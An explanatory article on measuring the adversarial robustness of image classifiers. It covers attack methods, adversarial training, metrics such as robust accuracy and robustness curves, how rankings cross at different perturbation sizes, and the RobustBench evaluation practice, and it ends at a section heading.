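# Adversarial robustness as a criterion for comparing classifiers: how it is measured, and whether it costs accuracy or interpretability

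## Adversarial examples and the measures of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a label from a fixed list. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. The classifier divides that space into labelled regions, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. If an image is close to a boundary, a small change in the right direction can move it to the wrong side, even if no person would notice the change.

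An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that an imperceptible change to a test image could alter a network's prediction almost at will, and that other networks, including ones trained on different examples, often misclassified the altered images too.

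The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When Goodfellow and his co-authors shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's numerical scale, the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The shift is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so such a file could not store it, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out.

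Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain why small changes to an input can have a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights averaging 0.1 in size, a shift of 0.01 per value raises the sum by about 150. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. In telling handwritten 3s from 7s, their linear model had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images attacked with ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Theorists are still studying why it is so widespread, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer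 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Researchers usually keep the original image's label for the altered image instead of asking a person to relabel it. They assume that a small change cannot have made the label wrong. That assumption is clearly safe for the panda. It becomes less safe as the allowed change grows, and adversarial examples can be perceptible, so researchers have to define "small" precisely before they can run a test.

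### Distances and threat models

Four distances do most of the work. Suppose that pixel brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and write v for the list of changes to an image, one number v_i for each pixel. The ℓ0 distance is the number of changed pixels. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change. Apart from ℓ0, which is simply a count, they all follow one formula,

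$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with p = 1, p = 2, and the limit as p grows without bound. Three changes to a 28-by-28 image show how differently they score the same thing:

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels, by 0.1 each | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 784 pixels, by 0.1 each | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

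In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. They declined to say which distance is best, since none matches human perception exactly.

A perturbation size ε can be interpreted only if the distance used to measure it is known. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows every change in the last two rows of the table, while an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 allows none of them. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that, for a given ε, the ℓ∞ limit is always the most permissive of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

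They also asked whether the choice of distance changes anything besides the units. For a single linear classifier, switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ only rescales the distance from every point to the boundary by the same factor, but the choice can change more than the units when the boundary is curved. They placed points around a parabola, each at ℓ2 distance exactly 1 from it. Measured in ℓ2, the classifier is perfectly robust to perturbations up to size 1 and then fails on all the points at once. Measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞, it fails on them one after another as the perturbations grow.

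Researchers usually test robustness on a few standard image sets, with a few standard limits on the size of the perturbation. For MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, the usual ℓ∞ limits are 0.1 and 0.3. For CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, they are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, or two, four and eight brightness steps. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, say they know of no stated reason for these values.

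The distance and the perturbation size are two parts of the threat model, the set of assumptions under which a robustness test runs. A third is the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Some tests also specify the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

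Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness needs a threat model. Without one, the statement "this classifier is robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. They also recommend white-box tests, because robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, but not the reverse.

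They acknowledge that limits on ℓp distance are a poor match for real attackers. Someone disguising a malicious program needs it to keep working but has no reason to change only a few bytes. They defend the convention by arguing that a classifier that fails under tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. A bad result under these limits is therefore a more reliable guide to real-world performance than a good one.

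Adversarial tests are also useful outside security, for finding rare faults. A million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

### Four attacks, and training against them

These attacks all search for an adversarial example, but they differ in the information they need and in whether they fix the perturbation size or try to minimize it.

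The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, takes a single step. The loss L is the number that training tries to make small, and it is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

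where x is the image, y its right label and θ the model's parameters.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time. If a step leaves the allowed region around the original image, PGD moves back to the nearest point in the region. Testers usually run the search several times, each from a different random point in the region.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. It minimizes the size of the change plus a constant c times a second term, which stays positive until the model gives that label. A search over c finds the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds, so that the size of the change gets as much weight as possible.

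Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary attack, which uses only the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original, typically random pixels, and moves along the decision boundary toward the original, keeping a step only if the label still differs. The attack requires a very large number of queries to the model.

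The same machinery can improve a model. Adversarial training means training on inputs that are attacked afresh at each step, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

S is the set of allowed changes, for example all changes of at most 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ in S that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the parameters on the attacked versions in the ordinary way, and repeats.

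If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a near-zero value would rule out any successful attack within S, but PGD only approximates it. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence, though they concede that it cannot exclude a rare point with a much higher loss that the search never reached. Their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Those figures apply only to the set S used in training, and a network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes may still be vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels.

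### What to report

All the common measures come from one quantity, the minimal perturbation. For a classifier f, a test input x with right label y, and a distance d, it is

$$r(x,y) = \min\{\, d(x,x') : f(x') \neq y \,\}.$$

If the classifier already gets x wrong, no change is needed and r is zero. The measures are different ways of summarizing the values r_1 to r_n for n test inputs.

**Robust accuracy** at perturbation size ε is the share of test inputs that stay correct under every allowed change:

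$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : r_i > \varepsilon \,\}.$$

At ε = 0 this is the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right.

**The mean and median minimal perturbation** are the mean and median of r_1 to r_n. Both have the advantage of not requiring a choice of ε. But the mean becomes infinite if the attack fails on even one input, because that input's value is recorded as infinite. The median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) records failures as infinite and reports medians.

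**The robustness curve** plots the robust error, 1 − RA(ε), against ε. It starts at the clean error rate and never falls as ε grows. Göpfert and colleagues proposed it to avoid choosing a single threshold. They also defined a "margin curve", which counts changes in the model's answer whether or not the original answer was right. The two curves can differ a lot for an inaccurate model, because a wrong answer can be very stable.

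**The area under the robust-accuracy curve** up to a cap c turns the curve back into one number. It has a simple reading. Input i adds a height of 1/n to the curve from zero up to r_i and nothing after that, so

$$\int_0^{c} \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(r_i, c).$$

The area equals the mean minimal perturbation with every value above c counted as c. This removes the problem of infinite values, but anyone who uses the measure has to justify the choice of c.

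**The share of correct answers retained** is RA(ε) divided by RA(0), the fraction of correctly classified inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. It separates fragility from inaccuracy, so an inaccurate classifier can still score well.

With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "cat" has a clean accuracy of 10%, a robust accuracy of 10% at every ε, a retained share of 100% and an infinite uncapped mean. Its area measure is 0.1 times the cap, which is low but not zero, so one variant subtracts the area that random guessing would produce. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes this variant and objects that it still weights the whole curve equally, including perturbation sizes irrelevant to the planned use. It proposes setting a minimum acceptable performance and measuring the fraction of plausible perturbation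 sizes over which the classifier stays above it.

**Certified robust accuracy** differs from the rest because it rests on proof. A certificate is a proof that no change below some size c_i can alter the prediction for input i. Certified robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certificate reaches beyond ε:

$$\mathrm{CRA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ c_i > \varepsilon \,\}.$$

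### Upper and lower bounds

For most deep networks nobody can compute r exactly, so published figures are bounds. An attack that succeeds hands over a concrete altered image, and there is no arguing with that. If it fails, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or the attack missed it. The share of inputs that survive an attack therefore includes every truly robust input and possibly some others, which makes it an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates err in the opposite direction. Every certified input is robust, but the method of proof may be too crude to cover some inputs that are robust as well. In short,

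$$\mathrm{CRA}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 inputs and certificates cover 50, the true robust accuracy on the 100 inputs is between 50% and 70%.

The upper bound can be very loose. Brendel and colleagues ran several attacks on the same MNIST network. The scores they report correspond to a median ℓ2 change of about 5.7 with FGSM and about 1.3 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, so testing only with FGSM would have overstated the network's robustness by a factor of more than four. On their CIFAR-10 network, the Boundary attack found the smallest median change of all the attacks, although it uses only the network's final label, so no single attack is reliable on its own.

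Sometimes the defence itself makes the bound loose. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the distilled networks with their new methods and succeeded on every image, showing that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. This pattern is typical of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail because the gradient has become useless to them, while the decision boundary is as close to the inputs as before.

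Carlini and colleagues list some checks for evaluations that overstate a model's robustness. Raising the perturbation limit ε should always raise the attack's success rate, and a very large ε should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't. If the gradient-free Boundary attack does better than PGD on the same model, something is wrong with the gradients.

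They also recommend combining attacks input by input. Suppose one attack breaks 30 of 100 inputs and another breaks 30 different ones. Each alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 40%, which is the figure to report. AutoAttack combines a fixed, standard set of four attacks in this way.

A robustness certificate applies only to the input that was checked. Certificates for a test set provide only the usual statistical evidence that the classifier will be robust on other inputs.

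### Ten test inputs

Even with exact values of r, different measures can rank two classifiers' robustness differently. Suppose classifier A has a minimal perturbation of 0.3 on each of ten test inputs. On the same inputs, classifier B misclassifies two unperturbed (r = 0), has a minimal perturbation of 0.1 on two more, and has 0.5 on the remaining six.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
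| Clean accuracy | 100% | 80% | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 100% | 60% | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 | 0% | 60% | B |
| Correct answers retained at ε = 0.2 | 100% | 75% | A |
| Correct answers retained at ε = 0.4 | 0% | 75% | B |
| Median minimal perturbation | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean minimal perturbation, no cap | 0.30 | 0.32 | B |
| Mean capped at 0.3 (area up to 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |

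All the rows are correct. They favor different classifiers because the robustness curves of A and B cross at 0.3, and each measure gives more weight to one side of the crossing. Under the capped mean, A leads for caps up to about 0.47 and B leads for larger caps.

The median does not depend on how badly B does on its four weak inputs. If B got all four wrong, its clean accuracy would fall to 60%, but its median would still be 0.5, well above A's. Its uncapped mean would drop to 0.30, the same as A's, even though A classifies every clean input correctly.

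To choose between A and B, we need to know how large a change the classifier has to withstand, which the table doesn't show. A is the better choice if attackers can't make changes larger than 0.2, but it is useless against changes of 0.4.

If one classifier's robust accuracy is at least as high as another's at every ε, it cannot rank lower by the mean, the median or the area, though it can by the retained share. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 100% to 80% retains a smaller share than one that stays at 70%, even though it is more accurate at both points.

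This is why several authors want papers to report the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plotted this curve, arguing that a few chosen sizes may not capture a classifier's overall behaviour. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also argued that evaluations should be based on the curve, but described accuracy at one fixed ε as still the standard measure to report.

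### Prototype classifiers

A nearest prototype classifier stores a set of prototypes, which are examples or learned points with known classes, and gives a new input the class of the closest prototype. With one prototype per digit, such an MNIST classifier consists of ten lists of 784 numbers, each of which can be displayed as an image. If closeness means ℓ2 distance, the boundary between two prototypes is the flat surface halfway between them.

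The prototypes need not be actual training images. Generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) finds them by gradient descent. For each training input, let d⁺ be the squared distance to the closest prototype of the right class and d⁻ the squared distance to the closest prototype of any wrong class. GLVQ moves the prototypes so as to reduce

$$\mu = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-},$$

which is negative when the input is on the correct side and approaches −1 as the right prototype gets much closer than the wrong one.

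Raw pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so on harder images researchers combine prototypes with a deep network. Any deep classifier can be divided into two parts, an embedding network and a classification head. The embedding network turns the input into a vector, often a short one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses 64 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. The classification head turns that vector into a class. A standard head computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum, while a prototype head compares the vector with stored prototypes. The prototype head's decision therefore depends on distances between embeddings, and two images that are nearly identical in pixels can have embeddings that are far apart.

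People call prototype classifiers interpretable, and Khan and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's decision process. A person can compare the winning prototype with the runner-up and see why the input went to one and not the other. Khan and colleagues also require the prototypes themselves to be interpretable, a condition that some models may not meet. Saralajew and colleagues, for example, let their prototypes leave the range of valid pixel values during training and acknowledge that the results may not be interpretable, though keeping the prototypes within range would have lowered accuracy by less than 1%. In a deep model, even if every prototype is a clear picture, the embedding network computes the distance to it, and that network is no easier to follow than any other.

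Khan and colleagues go further and say that a model is not interpretable if an imperceptible perturbation changes its prediction. If this were part of the definition, interpretable classifiers would be robust by definition. The narrower definition, that a person can follow how the model made its decision, leaves open how interpretability relates to robustness. Whether people can follow a given prototype model also has to be tested.

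## Five image classifiers whose order changes with the size of the perturbation

The numbers for classifiers A and B in the ten-input example were invented, but Risse and colleagues found the same kind of crossing among trained networks, at perturbation sizes researchers routinely use for CIFAR-10.

They compared five networks with the same small architecture: two convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, followed by two fully connected layers. Other researchers had trained and published the networks, using five methods:

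- Standard training (ST) takes no special measures for robustness.
- Adversarial training (AT) is the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues.
- KW, a method by Wong and Kolter, minimizes a provable upper limit on the loss that any allowed change could cause.
- MMR + AT adds maximum margin regularization to adversarial training. A network of this type is linear within each of many regions of the input space. The regularization pushes the edges of those regions, and the decision boundary, away from the training images.
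- MMR-UNIV applies this regularization to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ margins together, aiming at robustness in every ℓp distance.

Risse and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD for the ℓ∞ distance and with the Carlini-Wagner attack for ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, the robust errors under ℓ∞ were:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AT | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
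| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR + AT | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255, ahead of only standard training. The drop from third to fourth means little because the difference is one percentage point (0.92 against 0.91). The reversal between adversarial training and KW is much larger. Adversarial training leads by 5 points at 1/255, then trails by 11 at 4/255 and by 19 at 8/255. PGD can miss adversarial examples, but the 19-point gap would be an artefact only if PGD missed them on 19% more of the test images for KW than for adversarial training.

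If the errors rise linearly between the measured sizes, the two methods tie at about 2/255, one of the usual perturbation limits for CIFAR-10. A paper could therefore promote either method with correct results, by reporting errors at 1/255 to favor adversarial training or at 4/255 to favor KW.

These networks are now outdated. The best of them classified 27% of the test images correctly at 8/255, while the strongest CIFAR-10 networks in *Adversarial Frontiers* classify about 68% correctly.

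### Crossings made to order

Risse and colleagues also proved that such reversals can follow any pattern. For any two finite lists of thresholds with no value in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one has the lower robust error at every threshold on the first list and the other has the lower robust error at every threshold on the second.

The construction needs only points on a line, with class 0 on the left, class 1 on the right, and a wide gap between them. One classifier puts its boundary at the left edge of the gap, so only class-0 points are close to it. The other puts its boundary at the right edge, so only class-1 points are close. Both classify every unaltered point correctly. We can set the perturbation size at which the first classifier starts to fail by placing the class-0 points, and do the same for the second by placing the class-1 points.

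For example, seven points are enough to make classifier L win at sizes 1 and 3 and classifier R win at sizes 2 and 4. L's boundary is at −10 and R's is at +10. Class 0 has two points at −11.5 and two at −13.5, and class 1 has one point at 10.5 and two at 12.5.

| ε | Points L gets wrong | Points R gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

So we can't infer anything about the thresholds in between from a list of which classifier had the lowest error at each tested threshold. We can infer a bit more from the errors, because a robustness curve never falls as the perturbation grows. KW's error at 4/255 (0.57) is lower than standard training's error at 1/255 (0.60), so KW must have a lower error than standard training everywhere between those sizes.

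### Changing the distance

Risse and colleagues then plotted the same networks under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and the two plots looked broadly alike. Under both distances, MMR + AT trained against ℓ∞ changes had better curves than the version trained against ℓ2 changes, and better curves even than MMR-UNIV, which was meant for all distances.

The order still depended on the test. The version of MMR + AT trained against ℓ2 changes was more robust than MMR-UNIV at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 size of 0.1, and both are typical limits. The two models' curves cross under both distances, near 3/255 in the case of ℓ∞, so which model is more robust depends on the limit chosen. The reversal may therefore not be due to the change of distance.

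Linear classifiers show what a change of distance can do by itself. If a classifier decides by the sign of w·x + b, the smallest ℓp change that moves a point x to the boundary has size

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad q=\frac{p}{p-1},$$

with q = 1 for ℓ∞ and q = 2 for ℓ2. Göpfert and colleagues had derived this for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and Risse and colleagues extended it to every p from 1 upwards. A new distance changes only the denominator, so the curve stretches or shrinks but keeps its shape.

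However, two linear classifiers can have different stretching factors, and then a crossing can appear or vanish. Suppose the points (1, 0) and (1, 0.8) belong to one class, and their mirror images (−1, 0) and (−1, −0.8) to the other. Classifier F uses the sign of the first coordinate, and classifier G uses the sign of the sum of both. Every point is 1 away from F's boundary under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The points are 0.5 or 0.9 away from G's boundary under ℓ∞, and 0.71 or 1.27 away under ℓ2. G is therefore never more robust than F under ℓ∞, but under ℓ2, at perturbation sizes between 1 and 1.27, F fails on every point while G fails on only half of them.

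The effect is large in modern networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by the area under their curves. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks came first under ℓ∞ and 16th under ℓ2. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks came third under ℓ2 and 16th under ℓ∞.

### Thresholds and the data

When classifiers' curves cross, comparing them requires deciding which perturbation sizes matter. The size at which a change can alter the right answer depends on the dataset, so Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distance between any two images of different classes, using 10,000 images from each of the datasets below.

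A classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once perturbations reach half this distance, although they concluded that the conflict starts only at the full distance. A perturbation of half the distance can move either of two images to the midpoint between them, and a classifier can give the midpoint only one label. The table also gives half the distance and, for comparison, the perturbation size used to train the MMR + AT networks.

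| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | Half of it | Size used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 2/255 ≈ 0.008 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

By this standard, a limit of 0.3 is possible for MNIST but not for the traffic signs, where even 8/255 (about 0.031) is close to the point of conflict. These numbers are only upper bounds, because a person may notice that an image's meaning has changed long before it turns into another image from the dataset, and a larger sample can only lower the minimum.

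The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks were both trained against perturbations of up to 0.1, and the slope of both curves changed at about 0.1. The distances between classes don't explain this change. Risse and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted to the threshold, meaning that training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough from the images to pass the test at 0.1. Plotting the curve can reveal this overfitting, whereas the robust error at 0.1 alone would look excellent. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also found that robustness did not transfer across perturbation sizes, and treats this as expected when the training and test sizes differ.

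*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors spot AutoAttack's images almost perfectly. Other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. Detectability matters for a system that includes a detector, though an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too.

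### What papers report

Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single perturbation threshold, five used a handful of thresholds, and five examined the whole range. Three of the last five studied randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This method certifies each input up to a particular perturbation size, so plotting a curve over all thresholds takes almost no extra work. A fourth paper derived an error bound that depends on the threshold. Only the fifth measured full curves without relying on randomization.

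Practice in 2026 is mixed. Leading benchmarks still rank classifiers at one perturbation size, which *Adversarial Frontiers* criticizes. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), Jung and Szyller tested every size from 1/255 to 8/255 but gave their headline results at 8/255 to match the standard evaluation. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for control systems rather than image classifiers, reports a normalized area under the curve.

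Some researchers now publish the distribution of minimal perturbations, which contains the same information as the robustness curve for the correctly classified inputs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used a verifier to prove how large a change each image can withstand. For 11 of 12 standard MNIST networks, these values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit this pattern.

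Robustness curves still cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* computed curves for 30 defences and ranked them with AutoAttack at a range of perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking over that range. At the standard ℓ2 size of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks has a robust accuracy of 70.3%, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together has 58.9%. The second network overtakes the first at larger sizes and has a slightly larger area under its curve.

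Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places in the ranking. But *Adversarial Frontiers* found only one pair whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard perturbation size, which suggests that most of the reordering happens at smaller perturbations.

### New single numbers

Curves are hard to rank, so researchers keep proposing ways to condense them. *Adversarial Frontiers* proposes the Defense Optimality Index. For each test image, the index takes the smallest perturbation that fools each network in a pool, then keeps the largest of these values. The values kept for all the images define the curve of a hypothetical best defence. A network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the best defence's curve.

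The areas extend to the perturbation size at which even the imaginary defence fails on every image, so the cap cuts off no values. Each area is therefore a mean minimal perturbation, and the index ranks networks exactly as that older measure does. It avoids the choice of ε, but a few very robust images can still make up for many fragile ones. The paper acknowledges that the area does not show whether a defence is stronger against small or large changes, and that scores depend on which networks are in the pool.

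*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) raises a different objection, that areas depend on clean accuracy and so can't be compared fairly across models. This dependence is a problem for comparing attacks, which is the paper's subject, but someone choosing a classifier would probably want clean mistakes to count.

Averages of certificates have drawn harsher criticism. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, examined the mean size of the certificates that randomized smoothing produces, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. The size of a certificate is

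$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where σ is the noise level, p is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R grows very steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

A classifier that always gives the same answer has p = 1 everywhere, so its average grows without limit as the tester draws more noisy copies. Sun and colleagues compared it with a classifier that has p = 0.9 on every input, on a balanced two-class problem. With 50 copies per input, the constant classifier averages 0.565 and the other 0.544. With 100 copies the order reverses, 0.750 to 0.756, and with 200 it reverses again, 0.913 to 0.909. They also reached a record average on CIFAR-10 by changing training to favour easy images, partly by discarding hard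 ones. They recommend dropping the measure and reporting the distribution of p.

The robustness margin, which Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose in *Robustness Margin*, focuses on the fragile inputs instead. The user chooses a tolerable failure rate, such as 5%, and the measure is the largest perturbation size at which no more than that share of correctly classified inputs fail. The user still has to choose a number, but an engineer is more likely to know an acceptable failure rate than an acceptable ℓ∞ distance. In their experiments, reliably identifying the more robust of two networks took 100 to 200 images, depending on the estimation method.

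Jung and Szyller go further and deliberately look for the worst cases. They gave 1% of the training images a wrong label, choosing images likely to be near a decision boundary, and trained the network adversarially. Attacks of up to 8/255 then restored the original label on 91% of the planted images that the network had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 37%. Because the testers planted this weakness, the 91% is little evidence of how often the network fails on ordinary images. Jung and Szyller report the mean perturbation needed and the share of successes separately, and decline to merge them into one score.

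Two other proposals measure robustness without counting right and wrong answers. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) averages the network's confidence on worst-case examples over a range of perturbation sizes. *RDI* (2025) computes a score from statistics of the model's features, without running attacks. The main evidence for that score is that it ranks models in the same order as their accuracy under attack. This supports using it as a substitute that takes less computation, but gives no reason to trust it where the ranking under attack depends on ε.

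### The case for one threshold

Fixing a shared threshold in advance makes results from different groups comparable and stops authors from picking the perturbation size that favors their own method. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public ranking that uses ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these sizes from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that the correct label should stay the same. They also criticize a previous benchmark for using excessively large perturbations and for testing under threat models the models had not been trained for.

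One threshold is also enough when a user has a specific security requirement, such as withstanding any change of up to four brightness steps per pixel. But few image benchmarks start from such a requirement, and Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

A standard threshold can also fail to distinguish between classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without robust training to below 10% accuracy, so it switched to FGSM and PGD to compare them. A smaller ε might have distinguished them without overestimating their robustness, as weaker attacks do.

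In 2020, the computation required was a strong argument for testing at a single perturbation size. Risse and colleagues concede that curves for large datasets and state-of-the-art networks take a great deal of computation, because a strong attack has to search for the smallest successful change to every image. The argument is weaker now, because *Adversarial Frontiers* estimates a whole curve with 4,000 passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 to test a single size. Under ℓ2, its method estimated the curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 held-out networks. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the standard size, even when the new method used 12,000 passes.

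All these curves are estimates from attacks, so an attack that works better on one network than on another can create a false crossing or hide a real one. Complete verification would prove which crossings are real, but Bosman and colleagues found that it took too much computation to produce dependable distributions for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

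## The RobustBench leaderboard: standard attacks and the cost in clean accuracy

In the early years of robustness testing, researchers usually chose and tuned their own attacks, and many of their published figures were far too high.

The usual attack was PGD. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gave two main reasons why it can fail. One is that PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and the loss tends to level off after a few of them. Further steps then achieve little, so a test with 1,000 iterations is not necessarily harder than one with 100.

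The other reason is the loss. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the right label y. The network computes a raw score z_i for each class i and turns these scores into probabilities p_i with an exponential formula. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

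If p_y is almost 1, the other probabilities are almost 0, and so is every term in the gradient. A computer with limited precision may then round the whole gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can mask its gradients. The network becomes nearly certain of its answers, but the answers and the decision boundary don't change. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were almost all zero. When they divided its scores by a large constant, PGD fooled it on many more images. Without the division, even an improved PGD on the same loss left the network with 79.67% accuracy, although its robust accuracy is at most 40.22%. A researcher can mask gradients this way by accident, by training a very confident network.

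### The four attacks in AutoAttack

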